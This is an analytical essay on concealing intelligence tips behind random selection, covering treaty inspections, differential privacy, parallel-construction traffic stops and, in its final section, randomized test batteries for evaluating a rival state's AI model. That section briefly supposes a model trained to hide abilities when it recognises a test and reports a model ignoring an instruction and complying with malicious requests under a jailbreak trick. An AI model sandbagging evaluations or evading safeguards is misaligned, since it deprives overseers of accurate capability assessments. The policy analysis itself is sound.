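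In the 1960s, Maschler showed that an inspector gains by announcing his random schedule and committing to it, because the violator then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. But the host also learns the exact baseline rate from the announcement, and an inspector who departed from the schedule to follow up a tip would break the commitment that made the schedule effective.

In these games the inspector never has a tip, and he knows less than the violator because he learns nothing about violations in periods when he does not inspect. Von Stengel's main result is that the inspector's best schedule is the same whether or not he learns of earlier violations. The players gain or lose from violations and detections but lose nothing if a visit exposes an informer, so the inspector has no reason to make a visit look accidental.

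In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) survey the field, from the accounting of nuclear material to checks on the data that hosts report. They start from statistical testing, in which the inspector examines the evidence and decides whether the host has cheated. According to *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, how an inspector should divide his effort between two states depends on whether each extra hour of inspection adds more to the chance of detection than the hour before. If it does, he should concentrate on one state, chosen at random. If each hour adds less, he should divide his effort between them without randomizing, but that would give poor cover for a tip.

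Political scientists have paid more attention to secrets, though mainly to the host's. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often reject inspections because these reveal military weaknesses as well as violations, and that earlier research on how best to design verification ignored this problem. In their model, both sides see any sign that the host is arming, so the monitoring state has no source to protect. They do mention Carnegie and Carson's "disclosure dilemma", in which a state that reveals evidence of cheating may damage its ability to detect future cheating.

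Studying how well a tip is hidden requires reversing the statistical test, so that the host examines the inspector's choices and decides whether a tip prompted them. The host can infer a tip when there was none, or miss a real one.

In the 200-site example, a host that blames a tip whenever inspectors visit the guilty site will wrongly do so in 5% of the years without one. If the inspectorate always acts on its tips, the host will miss none of them. If a tip raises the chance of a visit only to 25%, the host will miss three quarters of them. If inspectors make 100 visits a year and always go to the tipped site, the host will again miss none, but it will wrongly blame a tip in half the years without one.

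### Putting a limit on the ratio

Computer scientists use this kind of test to measure privacy. A hospital might want to publish statistics about its patients without letting a reader work out whether a particular person was among them. Under a standard called differential privacy, it adds random errors to the results so that one person's record has only a limited effect on the chance of any outcome. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes the reader's task as a choice between two hypotheses, where the possible errors are false alarms and missed detections, and notes that a likelihood-ratio test best balances the two.

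The definition puts a limit on that ratio. For every possible outcome:

chance with the person's record ≤ e^ε × chance with a different record

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If ε is zero, the two chances are equal and the outcome reveals nothing. If ε is 0.69, e^ε is about 2, so no outcome can be more than about twice as likely with one record as with the other. This limit applies in both directions, because either record can take either place in the formula.

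An inspectorate could apply the same rule to years with and without a tip. The limit would then have to cover years when inspectors do not visit the site as well as years when they do. Guaranteeing a visit after a tip breaks the rule however high the limit, because a year with a tip and no visit is then impossible. This holds even with 100 visits a year, when the ratio after a visit is only 2.

With 10 visits a year, the inspectorate could lower the tipped site's chance of a visit from 100% to 95%. It would miss the site only one year in twenty, and a host that saw no visit could not be completely sure that nobody had informed on it. A visit would be 19 times as likely with a tip as without one, and a year without a visit would be 19 times as likely without a tip as with one. With 100 visits a year, the inspectorate could reduce the limit on these ratios to 2 by lowering the tipped site's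 chance to 75%.

Such a limit holds whatever the host already knows. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, express the guarantee as a limit on what an observer using Bayes' rule can infer, whatever other information he has. But it limits only what the draw adds to the host's suspicion. If the host already thought there was a 50% chance that a tip lay behind the request, a ratio of 5 would raise that to 83%, even though the inspectorate had kept within its limit.

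Ratios multiply from year to year, so an inspectorate would need one limit for the whole life of a tip rather than one for each year. If it allowed a combined ratio of 5 over three years, it could give the site a chance of about 8.5% each year, and inspectors would have a 24% chance of reaching the site at least once. If it instead raised the chance to 25% in the first year and returned it to 5% afterwards, the overall chance would be 32%. It would therefore do better to use the whole limit immediately, unless it had reason to think an inspection would reveal more later.

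### Searching for suspects while protecting others

Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they look for suspects among people's contacts. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of a person with a rare, stigmatised disease who has spoken about it to a specialist uncle and a small-town doctor. If the police arrest both men for fraud involving the disease, the neighbours may wonder how the two knew each other and work out who is ill.

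*Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) divides people into those an agency is looking for and everyone else, whose contacts the researchers want to protect. The agency starts with one known suspect and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any new suspects it finds. When it has found everyone in that group, it ranks the people it has not yet investigated by how closely they are connected to the known suspects, and investigates them in that order until it finds a suspect from another group. The researchers add random errors to the ranking so that no innocent person's contacts can have much effect on who comes next.

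The search within a group has no added errors, because it leads the agency from one suspect to another without relying on an innocent go-between. The loss of privacy therefore depends on how many groups the agency finds, not on how many people it investigates. If it finds k groups, the ratio is at most e^((k−1)ε).

The researchers tested the method on a network of about 236,000 film actors, linked by the films they had appeared in, and a larger network of scientists, linked by co-authored papers. They used a random process to choose the suspects. In the actor network, with ε set at 0.05, the limit on the ratio stayed below 2 in every case they described. When most suspects belonged to one large group, the limit levelled off at about 1.17 and the method found nearly as many suspects as an ordinary search. The method fell further behind when the groups were more even in size, and when they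 were all small, neither method found many suspects.

The protection covers the contacts of people who are not suspects, and the researchers suggest that informants might be among these people. It does not hide who the suspects are, since the agency is trying to identify them and may arrest them. Under a treaty, the protection might make it harder to infer from the inspectors' choices that a particular engineer had been in touch with a foreign government, but it would not stop the host from concluding that someone had informed on the plant.

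An inspectorate could not adopt the method unchanged, because Kearns and colleagues assume that nobody can see the investigations. They say their model does not fit cases where an agency has to interview a person's family or colleagues, since the choice of that person may itself reveal something. Inspectors arriving at a plant are just as visible as those interviews.

The researchers also mention that the agency could protect everyone's contacts completely by investigating the whole population without using the contacts. They reject this as too expensive and too intrusive. The equivalent in the invented country would be to visit all 200 sites every year, which would leave the host's belief at 10%.

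## How the inspected state can see through the cover

The host sees how inspectors behave as well as which site they choose. Its officials meet the team at the airport, walk with it through the plant and take notes. Anything they notice that is more likely after a tip than without one raises the likelihood ratio further, so inspectors' behaviour after a well-designed draw can still weaken the cover it provides.

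### Signs that a tip lay behind a visit

The clearest sign that a request rests on intelligence is a visit to an undeclared place, which a random draw among declared sites could not have produced. States could agree to let inspectors draw map squares at random as well, but in a country of 100,000 square kilometres, ten visits a year would give each one-kilometre square only a one in 10,000 chance of being visited that year. A shorter list, such as all the warehouses within five kilometres of a declared plant, would give better cover. Inspectors could also cite an open reason for the visit, such as a commercial satellite picture.

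Timing can give a tip away even when the site is in the pool. In the country with 200 sites and ten visits a year, each site's 5% yearly chance of a visit is only about 0.1% in any given week. Suppose an engineer flees abroad on a Monday and inspectors always follow up such a tip within seven days. A visit to his plant that week is then about 1,000 times as likely with a tip as without one, and a host that had put the chance of a tip at 10% would raise it to 99%. If inspectors instead pick a random date in the next twelve months, the ratio falls to 20 and the host's estimate to 69%. The delay has to vary, because officials would soon notice if visits always came six months after a defection. Waiting also gives the host time to remove the evidence.

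The host also sees the inspectors' names and luggage before they reach the plant. If the team includes a nerve-agent specialist who normally stays in the laboratory, or brings an instrument that detects only one chemical, the host can tell what the inspectors expect to find. The inspectorate can avoid this by sending the same mix of skills and equipment every time, as the INF Treaty's short equipment list more or less forced both sides to do. But specialists would then spend most of their time at plants that don't need them.

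Inside the plant, inspectors reveal that they have a tip if they head straight for one room or sample one vessel. Suppose the guilty plant has 40 vessels and makes the illegal product in one. Inspectors who sample one vessel at random have a one in 40 chance of choosing that one. If a tip takes them straight to it, the choice of vessel multiplies the site's ratio of 20 by 40, to 800, and the host's belief rises to 99%. If they sample four vessels, including the guilty one, the combined ratio is 200 and the belief is 96%. If they sample all 40, the sampling reveals nothing and the belief stays at 69%. Questions can also reveal a tip, so an inspector who asks about the night shift at one plant should ask about it at every plant.

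When an inspection finds nothing, an inspectorate without a tip would normally close the file. One with a tip may still believe its informer and ask for old shipping records or a second visit. The inspectorate could hide this difference by also following up some clean inspections at random. If it followed up one in ten of those without a tip and all of those with one, each follow-up would multiply the odds that there was a tip by 10. Following up half of those without a tip would lower the factor to 2, but inspectors would do a great deal of pointless work.

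The general remedy is to follow a fixed routine on every visit, but this limits how thoroughly inspectors can search any one building. A team with 24 hours and twelve buildings can spend two hours in each. If a hidden tank takes six hours to find, inspectors following the routine will never find it, even when the inspectorate knows which building it is in. They could instead spend one hour in each building and the other twelve in a building chosen at random. But if a tip decided that choice, it would multiply the ratio by 12, because a random draw would pick that building only one time in twelve.

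An inspectorate could withhold the tip from its team so that nobody hurries to the right room or looks nervous there. But inspectors who don't know what they are looking for may miss it.

### The record over several years

Even if every visit looks ordinary, the host can keep a list of them. The table shows what random selection alone would produce over five years if each of the 200 sites had a 5% chance of a visit each year.

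| Visits to a site in five years | Chance for any one site | Expected number of sites out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 154.8 |
| One | 20.4% | 40.7 |
| Two | 2.1% | 4.3 |
| Three | 0.11% | 0.23 |
| Four or five | 0.003% | 0.006 |

About 4.5 sites should receive two or more visits by chance. One more would not stand out on the list, so a tip that leads to two visits stays hidden from anyone who has only the list. Four visits to one site would stand out, because chance would produce a site with that many about once in 170 such five-year periods.

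The violator is harder to fool because it knows which site to watch. Without a tip, the chance of two or more visits to that site is only 2.3%. If the inspectorate always visited a tipped site twice in five years, seeing both visits would raise the violator's belief that there was a tip from 10% to 83%.

A host that is cheating at several sites can count the visits to all of them together. If it is cheating at ten of its 200 sites, the 50 visits made in five years should reach those ten about two or three times in all. Eight visits to them would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand, so the host could suspect tips even if no site was visited more than once. To prevent this, an inspectorate would need to limit the total number of tip-based visits in each country, as well as the number at any one site.

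### Testing the selection on purpose

A suspicious host can experiment to find a pattern instead of waiting for one to appear. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed how terrorists could do this with airport screening. The US aviation authority had introduced a system called CAPS, which compared passengers with a secret profile and flagged a few on each flight for extra checks. Passengers could tell when guards had singled them out. A terrorist group could therefore send its members on ordinary flights with nothing to hide, note who repeatedly got through without extra checks, and choose one of them for the attack.

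The two students modelled an airport that can search 8% of its passengers thoroughly. They assumed that a thorough search catches an attacker 75% of the time and the standard check 25%. If the airport picks all 8% at random, it catches 29% of attackers. If it picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, and the group has found someone whom the profile never flags, it catches only 26%.

No group can make enough test flights to be certain, so Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated how many it would need. Because the real scores were secret, the two tried several guesses about how terrorists and other passengers might score, and ran 7,000 simulated attacks for each guess and each number of test flights. Once the attacker had made four test flights without being flagged, the profile did worse than the lottery. After six, it was useless for identifying him. More accurate profiles made little difference.

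The three-point gap depends on percentages that the students admit they chose arbitrarily. A profile that nobody had tested could do much better than a lottery, and by their formula one that flagged half of all attackers would catch 51%. But a person's score changes little from one flight to the next, so each harmless trip helps to predict the next one. In a pure lottery, the group learns nothing from test flights because every passenger has an 8% chance of being selected on every flight, whatever happened before.

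A host could try something similar on an inspectorate. Suppose it thinks a foreign service is listening to one of its telephone lines, and has officials use that line to mention suspicious deliveries to ten sites where nothing is wrong. If each site normally has a 5% chance of a visit in a given year, inspectors would visit three or more of the ten in about one year in a hundred. If the false hints raised each site's chance to 25%, they would do so almost every other year. Three or more visits would therefore give the host good evidence that someone was listening and passing on what they heard.

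If the inspectorate drew sites at random and ignored tips, the host could learn nothing by planting false ones, but genuine tips would be useless. The inspectorate could instead wait for a second, independent source to confirm a tip, which would defeat simple bait but delay action on genuine tips. It could also limit how much any tip changes a site's chance of being inspected, so that the host would need more bait and more years to learn anything.

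### Traffic stops as cover for intelligence

Police in the United States have long used routine checks to hide intelligence tips. A federal agency learns from an informer or an intercept that a car may be carrying drugs, and asks local police to look out for it, often without explaining why. An officer follows the car until the driver breaks a traffic rule, pulls him over, and then asks to search the car or brings a dog to sniff it. The driver thinks he was unlucky. Police call this a "wall stop" or "whisper stop". It is a form of parallel construction, in which officials hide how they found their evidence by creating a second account of how they found it.

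Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side* traces the idea to government papers from the 1970s and 1980s. A 1983 document proposed that drug agencies develop their own evidence, to "build a firebreak" between a court case and the intelligence behind it. The earliest published rulings the group found on possible examples concern traffic stops in 1985. A Georgia state trooper later testified that he had stopped a driver for a genuine violation, but wanted the driver to think the stop was about traffic in order to protect an informer.

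Officials disagree about how common the practice is. A former chief lawyer for the US intelligence community told Human Rights Watch that it occurs in a small minority of criminal cases. An unnamed senior official at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) told the news agency Reuters that his agency used it every day.

Reuters brought the practice to wide attention in August 2013, after obtaining documents on how federal agents learned to "recreate" the trail of an investigation. The journalist CJ Ciaramella requested the agency's files under freedom of information law in *DEA policies on "parallel construction"*, and the agency released training material. Other disclosures were accidental. In New Mexico an officer mentioned a "whisper stop from DEA" to a dispatcher without realising he was being recorded. Another man learned the real reason for his stop only after his conviction in Arizona,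 when records emerged in a separate case in California.

In these cases the cover failed because people talked and kept records, not because anyone calculated the odds. But a guilty driver also has reason to be suspicious. Arthur Rizer, a former federal prosecutor who worked in the DEA unit that passes on such tips, told Human Rights Watch that when police find 20 kilograms of drugs in a car, the stop was probably not random.

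Border agents have used the same method with tips from cameras. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a network that reads number plates and flags unusual journeys. Agents then ask local police to stop the car. In 2022 a sheriff's deputy near San Antonio stopped Alek Schott, who was driving home from a business trip, and deputies searched his truck and found nothing. The deputy had deleted the group chat in which he and federal agents exchanged tips, but Schott's lawyers recovered part of it. Tau and Burke obtained more than 70 pages of later messages through a records request.

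The main legal objection is that the practice prevents defendants from challenging how their case began. US judges normally exclude evidence the government obtained through an illegal search. If the trial record starts with a stop for a faulty turn signal, the defence has no reason to ask whether an illegal wiretap came first. Human Rights Watch concludes that this violates the right to a fair trial, and wants Congress to require prosecutors to disclose the true origins of a case, with special procedures to protect informers. Officials reply that they must protect their sources, and Rizer recalled that colleagues in the unit were very careful not to break the law.

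US courts have mostly accepted the stops. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that police may stop a car for a traffic violation even if they really want to investigate something else. The stops are harder to defend when police invent the violation. In September 2026, in a case that involved no tip, a federal appeals court let a Louisiana couple continue their lawsuit over a stop for a supposed failure to signal, because video showed the signal blinking, according to Reason's *The 5th Circuit rejects qualified immunity for cops who searched a driver* (2026).

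Schott won his own lawsuit that month, Kirkpatrick (2026) reported in *Houston area man wins Fourth Amendment case against Bexar sheriff*. The jury awarded him $76, a dollar for each minute the deputies held him. The verdict was based on evidence that he had not committed the traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom, according to Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*.

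A stop can be legal even if the officers invented the violation. Human Rights Watch describes how another appeals court upheld a stop although the officers had lied to the driver about seeing a violation. Many courts also treat the officer at the roadside as knowing whatever the agents who sent him know, so the tip itself can justify the stop.

Although these rulings concern the rights of drivers, not states, they suggest a useful distinction for inspectors between a visit that has a genuine ordinary reason as well as a secret one and a visit whose ordinary reason is false. Inspectors can truthfully say they drew a site if a real draw selected it, even after a tip had raised its chance. But if the inspectorate picks the site itself and calls the choice random, it is lying, and a single leaked message could discredit its other selections too.

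### A draw the host can check

A host that fears such lies may refuse to take the inspectorate's word for the draw. The two sides could then produce a random number together. Suppose the 200 sites are numbered from 0 to 199. The inspectorate secretly chooses 137 and gives the host a commitment, a string of characters calculated from that number and some random padding. In practice the host can't recover the number from the string, and the inspectorate can't later claim that it chose a different one. The host then names its own number, say 92. The inspectorate adds the two numbers to get 229 and subtracts 200 because the total is above 199, which leaves site 29. Inspectors travel there and reveal 137 and the padding at the gate, so the host can check the draw but has no warning of the visit.

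The inspectorate committed to its number before hearing the host's, and the host chose its own without knowing the inspectorate's, so every site has an equal chance if either side chose at random. But the inspectorate cannot use this draw to act on a tip. If it wanted to visit site 54, it could go there only by refusing to reveal the number it had committed to, and the host would then know that it had a reason to pick that site.

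To leave some room for acting on tips, the inspectorate could also hide the weights. Suppose each site gets ten tickets, and each year the inspectorate must give 40 spare tickets to one site. If it has a tip, it gives them to the suspected site. Otherwise it chooses a site by lot. It commits to the full list of 2,040 tickets and to its own secret number before it hears the host's number, and the two numbers together pick the winning ticket. The site with the spare tickets is five times as likely to win as any other. If a guilty host sees its own site win one draw, the likelihood ratio in favor of a tip is about 4.9. It is slightly below five because the site might have received the spare tickets by lot.

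The inspectorate keeps the list sealed and gives the host a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows that a statement about sealed numbers is true without revealing the numbers. The proof would show that one site has 50 tickets, every other site has ten, and the winning ticket belongs to the site inspectors are visiting. The inspectorate's own number also has to stay sealed, because if the tickets ran in order of site number and the host knew which one had won, it could work out whether the spare tickets came earlier or later in the list.

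Such a proof would let inspectors convince the host that tips have only a limited effect, which they otherwise could not do. But a tip that arrived after the inspectorate had committed to the list would have to wait for the next one. The inspectorate would need to commit to new lists on a fixed timetable, because an extra list would suggest that a tip had arrived. The proof also could not show that a tip is honest, so it would not end the fear that governments might use the selection against their rivals.

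No arms control treaty appears to have tried either method. At the OPCW, hosts contribute no number to the draw. Members can compare the results with the published formula, but they would learn very little from one odd selection among more than a hundred.

### Whether a steered draw is still random

Nobody appears to have settled whether an inspectorate may secretly change the odds under a treaty that requires random selection. The case for allowing it is stronger under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires the Secretariat to weigh what it knows about each site. The draw was therefore never meant to give every site the same chance, and a tip is information about a site. The selection paragraph does not require that members see every weight, and a site whose chance has risen to 25% may still not be selected.

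The case for saying no rests on how members have understood that paragraph. If the Secretariat secretly added a factor to the published formula, its reports on how the method performs would mislead governments. A tip from one government also looks much like a nomination, and members never reached agreement on nominations. By calling the tip information, the Secretariat could avoid needing that agreement. Members would also find it harder to check that inspections are spread fairly among countries.

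The IAEA has less freedom to weight its selections, because its model agreement ties unannounced routine inspections to random sampling and doesn't mention weights. The agency could argue that statisticians often use unequal probabilities in random sampling. A host could reply that it agreed to surprise visits because chance, not another government, would choose the dates.

A guaranteed visit does not comply with either text, since nothing about it is random. A limited secret weight fits the wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention reasonably well but does not fit the method that members know about. The Secretariat could remove most of that objection by first asking members to approve the use of a secret weight and a limit on its size. They might refuse, and the request alone would lead every host to look for tips behind its inspections.

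## Random test batteries for a rival's AI model

A state that tests a rival's AI model chooses questions instead of sites, and its choice can reveal what it has heard. Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company and tells a foreign intelligence service that the company's new model is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that controls water plants. The foreign government wants to check this, but it can reach the model only through the company's online service. The company's staff can read every question, and so can security officers from the company's own government if they ask. If two hundred questions about water plants arrive the week after the researcher left, the officers will guess that the researcher tipped off the foreign government.

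A test battery is the set of items a tester gives a model in one evaluation. An item can be a question, a programming task or a simulated network the model has to break into. To provide cover for items based on intelligence, the tester could draw items at random from a large pool that spans many fields. Questions about water treatment plants would then appear among questions about tax law and organic chemistry whether or not anyone had sent a tip.

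The host sees less when testers can run the model on their own machines, as anyone can with a downloaded open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Leading American companies mostly keep their strongest models closed, while Chinese developers mostly publish theirs, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. China would therefore need cover for testing American models more often than the United States would for testing Chinese ones.

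### How far one field can rise unnoticed

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has a very large pool of items, divided equally among 40 fields, and draws 2,000 at random. Each field gets 50 items on average, with a standard deviation of 7, so most fields get between 43 and 57. One field is industrial control software, which includes the programs that run water plants.

The tester wants a precise pass rate in that field. If the model solves half the items, the standard error of the pass rate, in percentage points, is:

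100 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of items)

The table shows what the tester gains by adding items.

| Battery | Items on control software | Items in an average other field | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 items, plain draw | 50 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 2,000 items, field raised slightly | 60 | about 50 | 6.5 points |
| 2,000 items, field raised a lot | 200 | about 46 | 3.5 points |
| 8,000 items, every field equal | 200 | 200 | 3.5 points |

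If the field had 200 items, its count would be 21 standard deviations above its average, and anyone who sorted the questions by subject would notice. A count of 60 would not stand out, because chance alone puts 60 or more items in three or four of the 40 fields. But ten extra items hardly improve the measurement, and the tester still could not reliably tell a model that solves half the items from one that solves 60% of them.

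A host that knows which field its model is secretly good at will look only at that field, as the guilty host with 200 sites did. Suppose a tip raises the field's weight in the draw so that it gets 60 items on average. A count of 60 is then about 2.6 times as likely with a tip as without one, so seeing it would raise a host's belief in a tip from 10% to 22%. The tester should leave the exact count to the draw. If it always topped the field up to exactly 60 after a tip, a host that knew this would learn far more from that count, which comes up in only about one in fifty batteries without a tip.

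Even the small increase becomes easier to detect over repeated tests. If the tester examined five successive models this way, control software would receive about 300 items, compared with the 250 expected by chance. A total that high would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

### Asking about everything

The tester can avoid this problem by giving every field 200 items, as in the last row of the table. It then gets the precise measurement it wants without showing a preference for any field. The host could not infer a tip from the counts even if it knew exactly how the tester worked.

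Inspectors usually cannot do this because visiting every plant would cost too much, but asking a model more questions costs less. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compared models on hacking tasks that they could solve reliably. At the developers' advertised prices, a task cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 6,000 extra items would therefore cost about $37,000 with GLM-5.2 and $1,700 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Harder tasks would cost more. A single long run on one of the institute's simulated networks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

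Equal coverage works only if the fields are as narrow as the tip. The departing researcher mentioned water plants, but a field called "industrial control software" might also include lifts, oil refineries and railway signals. If only ten of the field's 200 items concern water plants, the tester learns little about the claim, but if the tester adds more, the host can see the focus on water plants. Dividing the pool into 1,000 narrow topics with 200 items each would take 200,000 items. A government could afford to run them, at about $56,000 at DeepSeek's price or $1.2 million at Z.ai's, but writing that many good items would be much harder.

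Instead of having experts write each test item, a government could write templates. One template might ask for a flaw in the control software of a given kind of plant, and a program could fill in each kind, so water plants would get the same question as breweries. Items made this way tend to be similar, though, so 200 of them give less independent evidence than 200 that experts wrote separately.

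### What a question gives away

A treaty inspectorate chooses from sites the host has declared, so the host learns nothing new from seeing a site on the list. A tester writes its own test items, so although a random draw can hide why an item was selected, the item's content can still reveal why the tester wrote it. For example, an item that mentions an unpublished flaw in a particular pump controller reveals that the tester knows about the flaw, even if the item was drawn at random.

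The safest remedy is to have people without access to secrets write the items from public sources. They could cover water plants, but would test the skill the researcher described only if it were an obvious choice. Officials who know the tip could ask for items on many related topics, so the writers would not know which one mattered.

The host company can also log the test items and train its next model on the answers, which makes those items less useful for later tests. An inspector who returns to a plant next year, by contrast, can still learn something new. The loss is greatest with simulated networks. UK AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a network of about 20 computers, and its chain of 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. A company that watched its model work through the chain could reconstruct much of the exercise.

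Some evidence suggests that models score higher on test items that were in their training data. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro two software tests. CAISI (2026) found that the model scored 74% on a public test, against 79% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 44% against 60% on a test that CAISI had written and not published. The wider gap may mean that public items were in DeepSeek's training data, though the tests also measure different skills. The Straits Times reported that the security firm Irregular found that a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. A tester that uses its private items through the host's service may therefore be unable to trust them again.

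A tester that sends thirty more questions about valves after the model gives a strange answer about them has shown what interests it, like an inspector who walks straight to one storeroom. It could instead let a fixed rule decide how many questions to ask. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that runs more tests where a result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough. To get a standard error of 5 points in every field, a tester using such a rule would need 100 items where the model solves half of them but only 36 where it solves nine in ten. The rule would then give an innocent explanation for asking more questions in some fields than in others. But the host also has the model's answers, so if it knows the rule and can mark them, it can work out when the tester should have stopped.

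Finally, the model or its operator may recognise the test. Two thousand unrelated expert questions in one afternoon would not look like ordinary use. The company could route them to a weaker model, or train the model to hide some of its abilities on such questions. Mixing in ordinary requests and spreading the battery over weeks and many accounts would make it harder to spot, but the government would then be testing covertly and might break the company's terms of use. Under an open agreement, the host would know about the test, so only its purpose would need to stay hidden.

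### Borrowing from exam boards

Exam boards have long had to stop candidates from passing on questions. The problem is worst in adaptive exams, where a computer chooses each question according to the candidate's earlier answers. The choice usually rests on item response theory, a statistical method that CAISI also uses to combine its results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

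chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A test question is most informative when its difficulty matches the ability of the person or model taking it, so that the chance of success is 50%. A question with a 90% chance of success provides only about a third as much information. If the computer always chose the most informative question, a large share of candidates would get the same few questions and could memorise them and pass them on to friends.

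One remedy, known in testing as "randomesque" selection, is to pick at random from the five or ten best items. In 1985 Sympson and Hetter, two researchers at a US Navy personnel laboratory, proposed a more exact method, which sets a ceiling on the share of candidates who may see any one item. Suppose the ceiling is 20% and simulations show that the computer would choose a certain item for 40% of candidates. Each time the computer chooses that item, it has a 50% chance of using it and otherwise moves to the next best. Skipping an item means that others are used more often and may then exceed the ceiling, so the board repeats the simulations until the shares stabilise.

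A government that tested many models could use such ceilings to make its items last longer. If it drew 2,000 items from a pool of 20,000 for each model, each item would have a one in ten chance of appearing in each battery. After ten batteries, about 65% of the pool would have appeared at least once, so the government would still have to write new items. If the ten models came from different companies that did not share their logs, each company would have seen only a tenth of the pool.

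The same device could limit how much a tip changes the choice of items. If an item appeared in 5% of batteries without a tip, and a tester with a tip wanted to use it every time, the tester could let a random number block it in three cases out of four. The item would then be five times as likely to appear with a tip as without one, instead of twenty times. Randomesque selection would help in a similar way. When the computer may pick any of the five best items, a tester that always chose the one a tip favoured would multiply the odds that it had a tip by five at that step. These factors multiply over the many steps of a long exam, so to keep the tip hidden, the tester could do this only once or twice.

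Exam boards use these methods to keep future candidates from learning the questions. They have no reason to hide why a candidate received a particular question, and none appears to have studied how well the methods would hide it.

### Keeping the questions from the host

The simplest way to keep a host from inferring anything from test questions is to copy the model and run it elsewhere, so that the host never sees them. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models from a public website and ran them on its own rented servers, rather than querying the companies' own services or those of other firms that host the models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI had used the same method in September 2025. CAISI could have spent a month asking the models about water plants, and nobody in China would have known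 unless it published the results.

A developer that keeps its model closed will not hand over a copy, but in principle the two sides could use a sealed computing environment. This is a part of a processor that encrypts the data it is processing, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The two sides agree on a test program. The processor then issues a signed statement that it has loaded exactly that program, and each side checks the signature. The developer sends in its model and the tester sends in the test items, both encrypted. The program runs the battery, releases the scores to the tester and erases the rest.

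The developer would want to stop the tester from smuggling out the model, so it could insist that only the pass rates come out, rounded to whole percentages. Forty such rates hold fewer than 300 bits, far too little to copy a model that takes up hundreds of billions of bytes.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a working version in 2025, described in the paper *Attestable Audits*. It ran standard tests on an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, while protecting both the model and the test items. That October, researchers in the United States announced an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, placed between a computer's processor and its memory, they extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign such statements. Someone who holds those keys can fake the guarantee. On AMD processors, the researchers recovered keys from software running inside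 the sealed environment.

The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a host would have if the test took place in its own data centre. The two states could put the machine in a neutral country, where both could watch it, but they would still have to trust its maker. A Chinese developer might not want to load its best model onto a processor that an American company had designed.

Sealing the test environment also makes some tests less useful. A tester that receives only scores can't read a strange answer about valves, and if it can send unlimited follow-up questions, the developer will worry about what it could extract. The scores could stay secret from the host, so the tester could concentrate on water plants without a random draw to hide its interest.

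### How governments choose their tests

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models since autumn 2025. NIST (2025), the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Later evaluations were narrower than that one, which covered 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test items, according to Tom's Hardware (2025).

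| Published | Model | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | 19 benchmarks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight capability benchmarks in four fields, and a censorship test |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine capability benchmarks in five fields |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine capability benchmarks in four fields, plus safeguards and resistance to hijacking |
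| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Two hacking tests |

None of these evaluations drew its fields at random. Most of the benchmarks are public, and their sizes depend largely on what their builders could find. The mathematics sets in the GLM-5.2 evaluation have 30, 55 and 58 problems, while the public software set has 489. Because the sizes already vary so much, a host could learn little from comparing one field with another, and would learn more by comparing each evaluation with the one before. Between May and July 2026, for example, CAISI dropped a test of abstract reasoning from its main list and added ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Secret intelligence isn't needed to explain that change, since ExploitBench is public and governments had been openly worried about hacking for months.

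Testers also have good reasons to keep the same items from one year to the next. UK AISI used 70 of its 96 hacking tasks in its comparison of open and closed models so that it could compare the results with older ones. A fixed battery gives excellent cover, because a tip cannot have influenced items that a government chose before receiving it. But the government has to wait to act on a later tip, as the OPCW does after it draws its sites in November. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its purpose was to show that it had not picked the ones on which the model did badly.

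The timing of these tests also needs little explanation, because they follow a model's release. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after release and its evaluation of GLM-5.2 after 22 days. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. Like a routine inspection, a test that follows every release doesn't imply suspicion of anyone. Testing a model that had been available for a year would raise more questions.

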